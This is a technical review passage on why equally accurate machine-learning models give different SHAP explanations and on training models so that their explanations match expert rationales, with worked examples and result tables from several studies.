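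The problem is the theorem's condition that the models make equal predictions. The paper defines a prediction as a yes-or-no label and SHAP values as shares of that label. But SHAP values depend only on the function a model computes and the background data used to fill in missing features. A tree model and a linear model that agreed on the label for every possible case would therefore have identical SHAP values for that label. The theorem makes more sense if the SHAP values explain the underlying scores, as in the example above. But then it compares a model that has learned the true pattern with one that cannot represent it, and the second will usually be less accurate.

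A linear model also leaves out nonlinear effects of single features. Suppose the risk of default is high for the youngest and oldest borrowers and low in between, and age doesn't interact with any other feature. A linear model may put almost no weight on age, while a tree model gives it a lot of credit. By the theorem, the gap should disappear when there are no interactions, but here it would remain.

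### How much of the gap comes from the kind of model

The experiments have the same difficulty as the theorem, since models can predict the same labels and still be different functions. The five models did not all predict the same label on 31.7 percent of the test cases, so they had learned different rules. The study shows that models can make the same decision for different reasons, but not that SHAP gives two explanations of one function.

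Logistic regression was also less accurate than the others, with an average test accuracy of 0.792, compared with 0.827 for XGBoost and 0.818 for the random forest. Thackshanaramana includes all five models in the Rashomon set, which requires a tolerance of at least 3.5 percentage points. Under a stricter tolerance, many of the comparisons between trees and logistic regression would count as comparisons between a good model and one that had missed part of the pattern.

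The explanation method may also account for some of the gap. The study used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. In its usual form, TreeSHAP handles a missing feature by weighting each branch of the tree by the share of training cases that went down it, while KernelSHAP fills in values from a background sample. When features are correlated, the two methods can give different explanations of the same model. Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison on five datasets with LIME, which treats every model the same way. Agreement averaged 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between trees and logistic regression, so the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear approximations, which make any two models look more alike. That is plausible, but using one method throughout could also have shrunk the gap, and the experiment can't separate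 the two effects.

Thackshanaramana regards another experiment as the paper's central result. It used 20 datasets and kept the split between training and test data fixed. Two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. The paper concludes that randomness in training explains none of the disagreement. But under the default settings in the XGBoost documentation, a new seed reproduces the same model, so the perfect correlation comes from comparing a model with a copy of itself. The paper also cites this experiment as evidence that the gap persists with more data, though the experiment did not vary the amount of data.

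The defendant example has an arithmetic problem. XGBoost ranks prior convictions first, followed by age, charge degree, juvenile felonies and sex. Logistic regression ranks age first, followed by prior convictions, sex, charge degree and race. The paper gives their Spearman correlation as 0.30. Each list omits one feature that the other includes, and placing the omitted feature last gives

$$1-\frac{6\,(1+1+1+4+4+1)}{6\times 35}\approx 0.66$$

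This is above the study's threshold of 0.5, so the pair would not count as a disagreement, even though the defendant would get a different main reason from each model.

Some of the gap between families remains despite these objections, and it was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. Thackshanaramana also tried six linear models with different loss functions and penalties. Their agreement was 0.76 to 0.83 with one another but only 0.39 to 0.47 with the trees. The choice between a linear model and trees therefore affects the reasons, but the study probably overstates how much of the difference is due to model family alone.

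### A score for each explanation

For use in practice, Thackshanaramana proposes the Explanation Reliability Score, which is the average correlation between the explanations that $k$ models give for one case $x$:

$$R(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(\phi_{M_i}(x),\phi_{M_j}(x)\bigr)$$

Here $\phi_{M_i}(x)$ is the list of SHAP values from model $M_i$, and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation. The paper considers an explanation stable enough to report with confidence if its score is above 0.7. If the score is below 0.5, the paper advises against treating any one model's explanation as definitive.

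To test the score, Thackshanaramana computed it from four of the models and checked whether the fifth agreed with them. It agreed in 89.2 percent of the cases that scored above 0.7 and in 34.1 percent of those below 0.5. The score therefore identifies cases where another model is likely to give similar reasons. However, the thresholds came from the same datasets as the test, and Thackshanaramana warns that they may not carry over to new ones.

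The score also depends on which models are compared. Going by the averages in the table above, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost would together score 0.72, high enough to report with confidence, while XGBoost and logistic regression would score 0.425, low enough for a warning. A bank could therefore move its explanations from one category to the other just by choosing different models to compare.

### Neural networks and a freight dataset

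A further experiment added neural networks and gave these averages:

| Models compared | Average Spearman correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks agree on their reasons only slightly more than a tree model and a linear model do. This fits poorly with the claim that the model family determines the explanation, and Thackshanaramana acknowledges it as a limitation. Thackshanaramana suggests that training can lead two networks to different solutions with similar predictions.

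An independent study of shipping records gives more reason to doubt that a model's family determines which features it relies on. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) predicted whether 5,964 consignments of medical supplies had traveled by air or by surface. They applied one SHAP method to six models: logistic regression, two kinds of tree ensemble and three neural networks of different sizes. Logistic regression and the two smaller networks relied heavily on the destination country and the type of product. The largest network, like the tree ensembles, relied mostly on quantity, price, weight and value. These three models were also more accurate than the others.

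Averaged over all cases, any two models' rankings of the 47 features had a correlation between 0.83 and 0.98, partly because the models mostly agreed on which features barely mattered. They agreed less on the top five. Balfaqih and Arief compared the top-five lists using the Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.44, or about three shared features out of five, and ranged from one shared feature to all five.

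They also checked that the explanations were faithful. Replacing a model's top five SHAP features with their averages changed its predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. This supports their conclusion that the explanations differed because the models relied on different features, not because the explanations were wrong.

### Training the same model again

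Models of the same family can also give different reasons. In *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, Watson, Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) trained neural networks on health records and genetic data, changing only the random seed or the order of the training cases. They measured consistency by training a separate model to identify which of two networks had produced an explanation. Their consistency score is close to 1 if this model does no better than guessing, and close to 0 if it is nearly always right.

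The score was 0.586 for predicting a marker of diabetes, 0.123 for diagnosing breast cancer and only 0.024 for predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records. These scores are not comparable with rank correlations, because two networks could have the same top features for every patient and still be easy to tell apart by small, regular differences in the values. The MIMIC-IV networks also varied in performance, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so some of the differences are between better and worse models.

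Watson and colleagues then trained groups of ten networks to make their explanations indistinguishable and averaged each group's outputs. Consistency rose from 0.024 to 0.101 on MIMIC-IV and from 0.586 to 0.937 on the diabetes task, but accuracy on the diabetes task fell from 83.1 to 72.3 percent. The researchers point out that networks could satisfy this training goal perfectly by giving every patient the same answer.

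For driving scenes, Spieker and colleagues compared the 100 boosted-tree models and 32 neural networks that had qualified for their Rashomon sets. They used Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all the models rank the features identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It was 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the networks. With $m$ models, the average Spearman correlation between pairs is

$$\bar\rho=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

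which gives 0.31 for the trees and 0.04 for the networks. By this measure, retrained boosted trees agreed less here than trees and logistic regression did in the 24-dataset study.

The models disagreed partly because their explanations did not always concern the same object. Each model first picked the object in the scene that it linked to the car's action, such as a pedestrian, and the explanation was about that object. When Spieker and colleagues counted only models that picked the object marked by human annotators, $W$ rose to 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the networks. The rise for the networks may be an artifact, because unrelated rankings from $m$ models give an average $W$ of $1/m$, which is larger when fewer models qualify.

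Spieker and colleagues found more reassuring results for the most important features, where the trees' agreement was between 0.6 and 0.9 on a scale meant to give 0 for chance. However, their formula assumes that a random model would call half of all features important. If each model picked just one of the 42 features at random, the score would be 0.91, because almost all the features would be labelled unimportant in both models. With five random picks each, it would be 0.58. High scores for very short lists are therefore weak evidence that the models share their main reasons.

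*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* separates three sources of randomness in neural network training: the initial weights, the order in which the network sees the cases, and dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step. The researchers trained 100 networks for each source, varying only that source, and another 100 varying all three. They then measured how much the networks' top features overlapped.

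On three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap most. Changing all three sources together had a similar effect, so the starting weights seem to account for most of the instability. Changing the starting weights also produced fewer near-optimal networks than the other two sources did, which shows that a small Rashomon set can contain very different explanations. On two image datasets, the effects of the three sources differed much less, and requiring the networks to be closer in accuracy barely changed the overlap. The study used one type of network for tables and another for images, so its results don't show whether the data or the network caused this difference.

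### What more data does

More data should help when the disagreement comes from chance patterns in a small sample. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, tested this by training the three best models for each of five datasets on samples of increasing size, starting at 16 cases. Below 128 cases, the explanations varied widely. As the samples grew, the models' explanations agreed more on three of the datasets, with correlations between sample size and agreement of 0.77 for COMPAS, 0.86 for diabetes and 0.88 for heart disease.

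The exceptions were a student dataset, where agreement was high from the start, and German Credit, where no model predicted well. The German Credit models gave similar explanations at some small sample sizes, so agreement can be high among models that have learned almost nothing.

The convergence is less impressive than the correlations suggest. Poiret and colleagues defined the consensus as the average explanation at the largest sample size, so models trained on samples close to that size were bound to come close to it. In a separate test, which compared each model with versions of itself trained on different parts of the data, the correlation with sample size was 0.89 for COMPAS but only 0.46 for diabetes and 0.41 for heart disease. The last two were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

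More data cannot remove every kind of disagreement. In the example with missed payments and card use, a million more customers would only make the linear model's estimates more precise, and its rule would still leave out the product. A large dataset also doesn't guarantee that retrained networks will agree. MIMIC-IV, with 383,220 patients, had the lowest consistency score in the study by Watson and colleagues.

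### Where the disagreement is largest

The scores come from different tasks and measures, so they don't support a general ranking of the causes of disagreement. In the 24-dataset study, switching between a linear model and trees lowers agreement the most. Retraining a neural network can lower agreement nearly as much as changing the model family. Retraining boosted trees lowers agreement only if the training involves randomness, and the effect then ranges from modest in the freight data to severe in the driving scenes.

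Noise in the SHAP calculation is usually a smaller problem than disagreement between models. When Thackshanaramana reran KernelSHAP on an unchanged model, the variance was 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. But *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports that two runs of SHAP on the same neural network, trained on a credit dataset, ranked different features first in 43 percent of comparisons. A better choice of background data reduced this only to 32 percent. On two other datasets, the leading feature stayed in first place about 96 percent of the time.

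Agreement is most dependable between linear models and about which features hardly matter, but models can also agree on the main reasons for their predictions. When Balfaqih and Arief retrained their tree ensembles on new splits of the freight data, the top-five lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.76 to 0.80, or more than four shared features out of five. For one of the neural networks, the figure was 0.38, or fewer than three. The full rankings, however, were most stable for logistic regression, at 0.92 compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the trees, because the many features that had almost no effect on the trees' predictions changed order from one split to the next.

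## Training a model so that its explanations match expert annotations

When equally accurate models rely on different features, the data cannot show which model to prefer, but an expert sometimes can. A radiologist knows that a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray has no bearing on whether a hip is broken. Explanation-guided learning uses this kind of knowledge during training. Some or all of the training cases come with a rationale, a human marking of the evidence a model ought to use, and training minimizes

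$$L=L_{\text{pred}}\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\lambda\,L_{\text{exp}}\bigl(E(f,x),R\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual prediction loss, which grows as the prediction $f(x)$ departs from the label $y$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, grows as the explanation $E(f,x)$ departs from the rationale $R$. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training. The second term is meant to make the network base its predictions on the evidence marked in the rationales, but a match between explanations and rationales implies this only if the explanations stay faithful while training changes them.

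### The gradient penalty

The best-known version comes from *Right for the Right Reasons*, a 2017 paper by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, gives the full loss:

$$L=-\underbrace{\sum_n\log p_n(y_n)}_{\text{right answers}}+\lambda_1\underbrace{\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\lambda_2\underbrace{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}_{\text{small weights}},\qquad g_{nd}=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p_n(k)$$

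The index $n$ runs over the training cases, $k$ over the classes and $d$ over the features, and $p_n(k)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ in case $n$. The first term is small when the correct class, $y_n$, gets a high probability. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert marked feature $d$ as irrelevant to case $n$, and 0 otherwise. The factor $g_{nd}$ is the input gradient for that feature, computed on the log probabilities. The third term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

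The penalty shrinks gradients only on irrelevant features. Ross left relevant features unpenalized because nobody knows in advance how large their gradients should be, and in many models they should be small for cases far from the decision boundary. $\lambda_1$ is hard to choose because validation data usually contain the same shortcut as the training data, so a network that uses the shortcut scores well on both. Ross advises raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size.

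In one test, a network learned to recognize handwritten digits from images with a small gray square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Trained on labels alone, the network got 99.6 percent of the training images right but only 55 percent of the test images. When annotations marked the squares as irrelevant, it got 96 percent of the test images right, the same as on ordinary digits. In another test, on small colored images that two different rules could classify, networks trained without the penalty always learned the same rule, and adding the penalty made them learn the other. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5 percent of the data, though 50 were enough when every training batch included annotated ones.

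The penalty can also be useful without expert annotations. Ross trained a network, marked the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trained a second network that had to rely on other features. On the digits, the second network reached normal accuracy even though nobody had annotated the squares. Repeating the procedure produces a series of accurate models with different reasons, and an expert can choose among them.

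Researchers had used human rationales to train simpler text classifiers since at least 2007. After 2017, most researchers kept the two-part loss and replaced the input gradient with another explanation method. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) lists versions that penalize a feature's contribution to the predicted probability, its influence on training, or its rank among the features. Other researchers had an expert repeatedly inspect the network's explanations, mark the mistakes and retrain the network. In a 2020 study of diseased plant leaves, Schramowski and colleagues found that networks were relying on the nutrient solution behind the leaf, and used such corrections to stop this.

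### How a network can meet the penalty and keep the shortcut

A gradient describes the network only in the immediate neighborhood of a training case. Suppose $s$ is 1 for an X-ray with a hospital tag and 0 for one without, and the network's predicted probability of a fracture is

$$f(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(s-1/2)}}$$

The prediction is 0.00005 without the tag and 0.99995 with it, so the tag determines the prediction. Yet the gradient is only about 0.0009 at both $s=0$ and $s=1$, because the curve is nearly flat at both ends. It climbs in the middle, where the gradient reaches 5 but there are no X-rays. If the 20 in the formula were a 2, the tag would matter much less, moving the prediction only from 0.27 to 0.73. But the gradient at the data points would be 0.39, and a penalty on the squared gradient would be nearly 200,000 times as large. The penalty would therefore favor the network that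 relies more on the tag.

Ross's version takes logarithms first, so the curve above no longer avoids the penalty. With two classes, the quantity it squares is $1-2f$ times the slope of the logit, the number that the network converts into a probability at the last step. The logit here is $20(s-\tfrac12)$, which has a slope of 20, so the penalty is about 400 at each data point. But the network can flatten the logit too. If the logit is $20\,(f(s)-\tfrac12)$, where $f$ is the curve above, its slope at the data points is 0.018 and the penalty is 0.0003. The final prediction still runs from 0.00005 to 0.99995. Any logit that is flat around the data points and steep between them can combine a small penalty with a large change in the prediction, and neural networks can easily represent such functions.

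Heo and colleagues saw this happen in a small network trained on points in a plane, with the vertical position marked as irrelevant. The penalty succeeded at every training point, where the boundary between the classes ran almost straight up. Between the points the boundary curved, so the prediction still depended on the vertical position. A strong penalty on the weights straightened the boundary by making the whole function smoother. They also proved, for a simpler type of model, that even when the gradient for the irrelevant feature is exactly zero at every training point, the output can still change with that feature unless the model is very smooth. Smoothing the model also weakens its response to relevant features.

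Work on manipulated explanations had already shown that a model's explanations may not reflect its behavior. In the attack described earlier, a dishonest developer builds a model that decides by race but produces explanations naming a harmless feature. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, cite several demonstrations that someone can change an explanation map without a proportional change in the model's behavior. Explanation-guided learning can produce the same mismatch without a dishonest developer, because its loss directly rewards better-looking explanations.

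The danger is greater if the explanation method doesn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) trained two networks of identical design to answer questions such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. One had to learn the spatial relation, while the other could succeed by counting all the red squares. Widely used explanation methods failed to tell the two networks apart. A training penalty computed from such a method would do little to favor the first network over the second.

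### Moving the irrelevant features during training

Instead of penalizing the gradient, Heo and colleagues change the irrelevant features during training and require the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\Bigl\{\ell\bigl(f(x_n),y_n\bigr)+\alpha\max_{|\epsilon|\le\kappa}\ell\bigl(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction loss, $m_n$ is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so that $\epsilon$ changes only irrelevant features. The maximum is over changes up to a size of $\kappa$, and selects the one that gives the highest loss. With $\kappa=1$, this would detect the X-ray network's reliance on the tag, because adding or removing the tag reverses its prediction. With $\kappa=0.2$ it would not, since $f(0.2)$ is still only 0.002. The changes must be large enough to cross the gap between the data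 points, whereas a monotone constraint restricts the model over a feature's whole range.

The researchers compared the two approaches on digits with a color decoy, on the plant leaves, and on skin lesions, where half of the harmless lesions had a colored patch in the picture. They divided the test images into groups, such as harmless lesions without a patch, and reported the accuracy (in percent) for the group with the worst result:

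| Training | Digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labels only | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The combination does so well on the digits because half of each image is irrelevant. Changing irrelevant features during training works less well when there are many of them, as Heo and colleagues show for random changes in a linear model. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features are exact copies of the label, and the one relevant feature equals the label plus noise with variance $1/K$. Training with random noise on the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K=10$ and $D=90$, that is only 0.1, because the noise on the 90 copies averages out and together they still predict the label accurately.

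The worst-group figures for skin lesions also don't show that accuracy on cancers fell. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9 to 67.1 percent, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6 percent to 63.2 percent with the penalty and to 70.4 percent with the combined method. A clinic might reasonably prefer the network that uses the shortcut, because missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm.

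### Three shortcuts, four objectives

Dembinsky and colleagues, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), tested whether better explanations come with better behavior. They pasted gray pictures of clothing onto color photographs, and the task was to name the type of clothing, out of ten. Since they made the images themselves, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the garment, and they used that outline as the rationale. There were 20,000 training images for each version of the data, and the versions had different shortcuts:

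- **Patch:** a colored square in the upper left corner, with a color for each type of clothing.
- **Background:** a type of photograph for each type of clothing.
- **Color:** a tint over the whole image, again matched to the clothing.

The shortcut matched the garment in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the images, depending on the version of the training set, and one other version had no shortcut. The researchers trained ResNet18, a standard image network, from random weights, and ViT-B/16, a transformer pretrained on a large collection of photographs.

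The four training objectives came from VisFIS, an earlier method described below. Two of them use the rationale to edit the input, and the other two use it to judge the explanation:

| Objective | Input | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Garment on a plain background, $x_e$ | Prediction loss on $x_e$ |
| Uncertainty | Image with the garment covered, $x_u$ | Distance of the prediction from equal probabilities for all classes |
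| Invariance | Full image | Share of the attribution that lies outside the garment |
| Alignment | Full image | One minus the cosine similarity between the attribution map and the garment's outline |

The attributions in the last two rows are input gradients, scaled so that each map has the same total. The researchers tried five values of $\lambda$ for each objective, with five random seeds each, and also tested all four objectives together. They evaluated every trained network on four questions.

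The first question was whether the network became more accurate on test images with random shortcuts. With ordinary training, accuracy on these images fell as the training shortcut grew stronger, which showed that the networks had learned to rely on the shortcut, as intended. The objectives that edit the input raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and nearly all of that gain came from Sufficiency. The objectives that penalize attributions raised it by at most 1.6 points. The improvements were largest for strong patch and background shortcuts. Without a shortcut, no objective helped noticeably. Accuracy often fell on test images that had the same shortcut as the training data, where a network that ignores the shortcut loses a cue that still gives the right answer.

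Even the 1.6-point gain may be partly luck. For each objective, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the value of $\lambda$ with the highest accuracy on the randomized test images and reported its accuracy on those same images. The best of five values will usually score somewhat higher than the baseline even if the objective has no effect. All the objectives had this advantage, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the size of any single gain.

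The researchers also tested what the networks relied on by comparing their accuracy when shown only the garment and only the shortcut. Sufficiency again gave the clearest improvement, with more correct answers from the garment and fewer from patches and backgrounds. Uncertainty sometimes weakened the response to the shortcut, but often weakened the response to the garment too.

The order reversed for the third question, plausibility. Invariance and Alignment increased the share of attribution inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, while Sufficiency had a smaller effect. The increase was strongest for input gradients, which training had optimized, and for two closely related methods. It was weaker and less regular for LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image. If the networks had stopped using the rest of the image, we would expect all six methods to show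 it. The uneven result suggests that training partly changed the gradients rather than what the networks relied on.

The last question was whether the explanations became more faithful. The test removes pixels in steps, once from the most important to the least and once in the opposite order. A faithful explanation should make the prediction change early in the first case and late in the second. The score is

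$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,(L_i-M_i),\qquad w_i=\Bigl(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Bigr)^3$$

where $M_i$ is 1 if the original prediction survives $i$ steps of removing the most important pixels, and 0 if it doesn't. $L_i$ is the same for the least important pixels, and the weight $w_i$ makes the early steps count most. No objective raised this score reliably. With strong background shortcuts, Sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the garment, yet the score fell for all six explanation methods.

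A score can fall without the explanations getting worse. When a network relies on a small patch, an explanation can easily score high by pointing to the patch, because removing a few pixels changes the prediction. Removing so few pixels has less effect on a network that recognizes the whole garment. Scores from two networks therefore depend on the networks as well as the explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest another cause, that training shifted the explanations toward the garment more than it shifted the networks' behavior.

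### Why removing evidence works better than penalizing attributions

The X-ray example shows why Sufficiency can succeed where a gradient penalty fails. Suppose we replace the tag variable in each training image with its average, $s=\tfrac12$, and leave the bone unchanged. The network that relies on the tag now predicts 0.5 for every patient, so its loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, on each edited image, compared with 0.00005 on the originals. The network can reduce this loss only by learning something from the bone; flattening the curve around $s=0$ and $s=1$ has no effect on it.

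Scaling the attributions, as Invariance and Alignment do, doesn't stop a network from relying on the tag while its attributions fall almost entirely on the bone. Suppose the network adds a measurement of the bone, $x$, to the earlier flattened logit. At the data points, the gradient is 1 for the bone and 0.018 for the tag, so the bone gets 98 percent of the attribution. But adding the tag shifts the logit by 20, while raising $x$ by one unit shifts it by 1.

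Sufficiency also has a gap, because it doesn't prevent the network from using the shortcut when the shortcut is present. A network could learn to read the bone in the edited images and still rely on the tag when the two conflict in the originals. Training images with a misleading shortcut discourage this, because once a network can recognize the garment, relying on the garment lowers the loss on those images. The DFKI experiment had about 1,000 of them among its 20,000 training images at the highest strength, and there would be none if the shortcut were always right.

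Neither approach removes a color shortcut, because the tint covers the garment as well as the background. A garment cut out of its background keeps the tint, so a network can still use it to predict the label. Penalizing attributions outside the garment also fails, since the network can read the tint from the garment's own pixels. Its explanation would then lie entirely inside the outline and score perfectly for plausibility, even if the network ignored the garment's shape. An outline marks which pixels a network should use, but not which property of those pixels. Removing the shortcut would require varying the color itself, for example by giving each training image a random tint.

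An earlier study, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019), had similar results. It used images with one or two crosses and a marker whose position indicated how many crosses there were. When this relationship was reversed in the test images, ordinary networks misclassified every image. Networks did well if the area outside the crosses was scrambled during training, even though their saliency maps still highlighted the marker. Gradient penalties moved the maps away from the marker, but training was unstable and the networks never reached the best accuracy. On medical images, the study found no strong relationship between how well a network's attributions matched the expert's marking and how well it handled new data.

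### Training with random rationales

A network may improve after training with rationales for reasons unrelated to what the experts marked. The extra loss also disturbs training, and some disturbance can improve a network. The DFKI experiment did not test for this, but researchers who study visual question answering have, by giving networks meaningless rationales.

In visual question answering, a network answers a written question about a photograph. It can often guess from the question alone, because bananas are usually yellow. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two methods for making networks look at the picture, HINT and SCR. Both use human markings of the important regions to correct the network's gradients. The test data had different common answers from the training data, so guessing from the question would fail.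 The researchers compared human markings with three useless kinds, and found these test accuracies (in percent):

| Regions marked as important | HINT | SCR |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Those people chose | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Those people considered unimportant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, the same throughout training | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing during training | 48.1 | 49.2 |

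The networks made the full gain of eight or nine points without any useful information about where to look. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra loss made the networks worse at the training questions, so the networks relied less on the usual answers, which were wrong in the test. To check this, they dropped the markings and added a loss that pushed the score of every answer toward zero. When they applied this loss to just 1 percent of the training data, the network reached 48.9 percent accuracy. On data where the usual answers were the same in training and test, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy.

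The human markings had some effect on the explanations. Networks trained with them were more likely than the others to be most sensitive to a region that people considered important, but this was true of only 30 percent of the correct answers with HINT and 20 percent with SCR.

Poor annotations may be part of the reason. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such tests include many questions for which the network never receives the relevant object, so no method could make the network use it. Annotations can also mark the wrong objects. In one large dataset, matching objects by their position in the image marked an average of 5.4 per question as relevant, while matching by meaning marked 2.6. If half of the marked objects are irrelevant, human annotations have less of an advantage over random ones.

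Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, found a clear difference between human and random rationales. They combined the four objectives that the DFKI group later tested separately, and measured accuracy (in percent) on questions with a different mix of answers from the training data:

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Labels, with random parts of the image hidden | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
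| VisFIS with human rationales | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random rationales | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

The rationales in the first two datasets are only loosely "human", since they come from the programs that generated the questions. VisFIS did worse than ordinary training when given random rationales, which makes sense because Sufficiency then trains the network to answer from arbitrary parts of the picture. In the same comparison, the losses behind HINT and SCR gained at most 1.2 points over training on labels alone.

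The second row of the table also serves as a control. On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes, Sufficiency alone improved accuracy by 4.1 points, but hiding random parts of the image, without any rationale, improved it by 2.3 points.

Alignment alone gained 4.8 points there, slightly more than Sufficiency. This result conflicts with the DFKI results, possibly because these networks received a list of detected objects instead of pixels. An attribution to a whole object may be harder to adjust without changing what the network does, though nobody has tested this explanation.

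Ying and colleagues also examined 4 million individual predictions and found that a plausible explanation was a sign of a correct answer only when the explanation was also faithful. Among the most faithful explanations, the prediction was right about 90 percent of the time when the explanation fully matched the rationale, and about 12.5 percent of the time when it matched least. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy. For whole networks, adding measures of good reasoning, such as invariance to irrelevant objects, did not improve predictions of accuracy on the shifted data. Accuracy on ordinary test data alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted data, compared with 0.852 when these measures were added.

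Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, found that training text classifiers to match genuine human rationales as exactly as possible was not necessarily the best way to improve their accuracy. Some rationales leave out information that the classifier needs.

### Rationales and agreement between models

Rationales could also make models more alike, by ruling out some of the rules that fit a small dataset equally well. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, report that they do. They object to adding the two losses together because the losses can pull the weights in opposite directions, so their method alternates between two stages:

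1. Update the whole network to predict the labels, as usual.
2. Hide everything outside the rationale and compute the network's internal features for what remains. Then adjust one added layer so that the features of the full image resemble those of the masked image.

Their tasks had two classes each: triangles pointing up or down, simple drawings of foxes and cats that differ in the shape of the head, and photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in the size of the beak. They trained ten networks on the same data and measured how often two of them gave the same answer:

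| Task and number of training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two stages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Foxes and cats, 50 | 56.0% | 60.0% | 92.7% |
| Foxes and cats, 500 | 78.2% | 70.7% | 94.4% |
| Triangles, 50 | 71.1% | 66.9% | 94.9% |
| Birds, 60 | 58.4% | 75.3% | 87.0% |

These figures are for predictions, not explanations. Tao and Shokri infer that the networks most probably use the same reasons, but that does not follow, as Models A and B showed. The networks' mistakes are better evidence. With 50 drawings of foxes and cats, the two-stage networks were right only about 75 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, two of them would agree on about 63 percent of the images. They agreed on 93 percent, so they mostly make the same mistakes, which suggests that they share a rule, though not quite the intended one.

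Tao and Shokri tested whether the networks had learned the intended rule by giving them new shapes that follow it. This is a better test than inspecting saliency maps because it depends on what the networks do. After training on 50 images of foxes and cats, the two-stage networks told bare triangles from circles with 77 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for label-only training and 62 percent for the gradient penalty. The advantage shrank with more data and disappeared when the networks were trained on 1,000 images, only a tenth of them foxes.

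The gradient penalty rarely beat label-only training in these experiments. The two-stage method, like Sufficiency, hides part of the input. The experiments compared it with label-only training and the gradient penalty, so they don't show how much of the benefit would come from simply training on the masked images.

### Target explanations from physics

Dembinsky and colleagues accept that penalties on attributions can work when the rationale reflects the process that produced the data. Their example is *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, in which Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a growing crack in a sheet of aluminum. The input shows how far each point on the surface has moved under load. Ordinary networks tended to focus on the crack itself, where the measurements contain errors. Fracture mechanics has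 a standard formula for the stress around a crack tip. The researchers fitted it to each measurement and used the regions of high stress as the target explanation.

They made two versions of this target. One marks each point as either high-stress or not, and the other fades gradually as the stress falls. As a control, they added two deliberately misleading targets in the corners of the image. They trained ten networks for each target, and ten more without any:

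| Target | Prediction loss | Faithfulness score before guidance | Faithfulness score after | Reliability on the most different specimen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stress, all or nothing | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Stress, fading | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Lower is better for the first three columns of numbers, including the faithfulness score, which comes from a deletion-type test.

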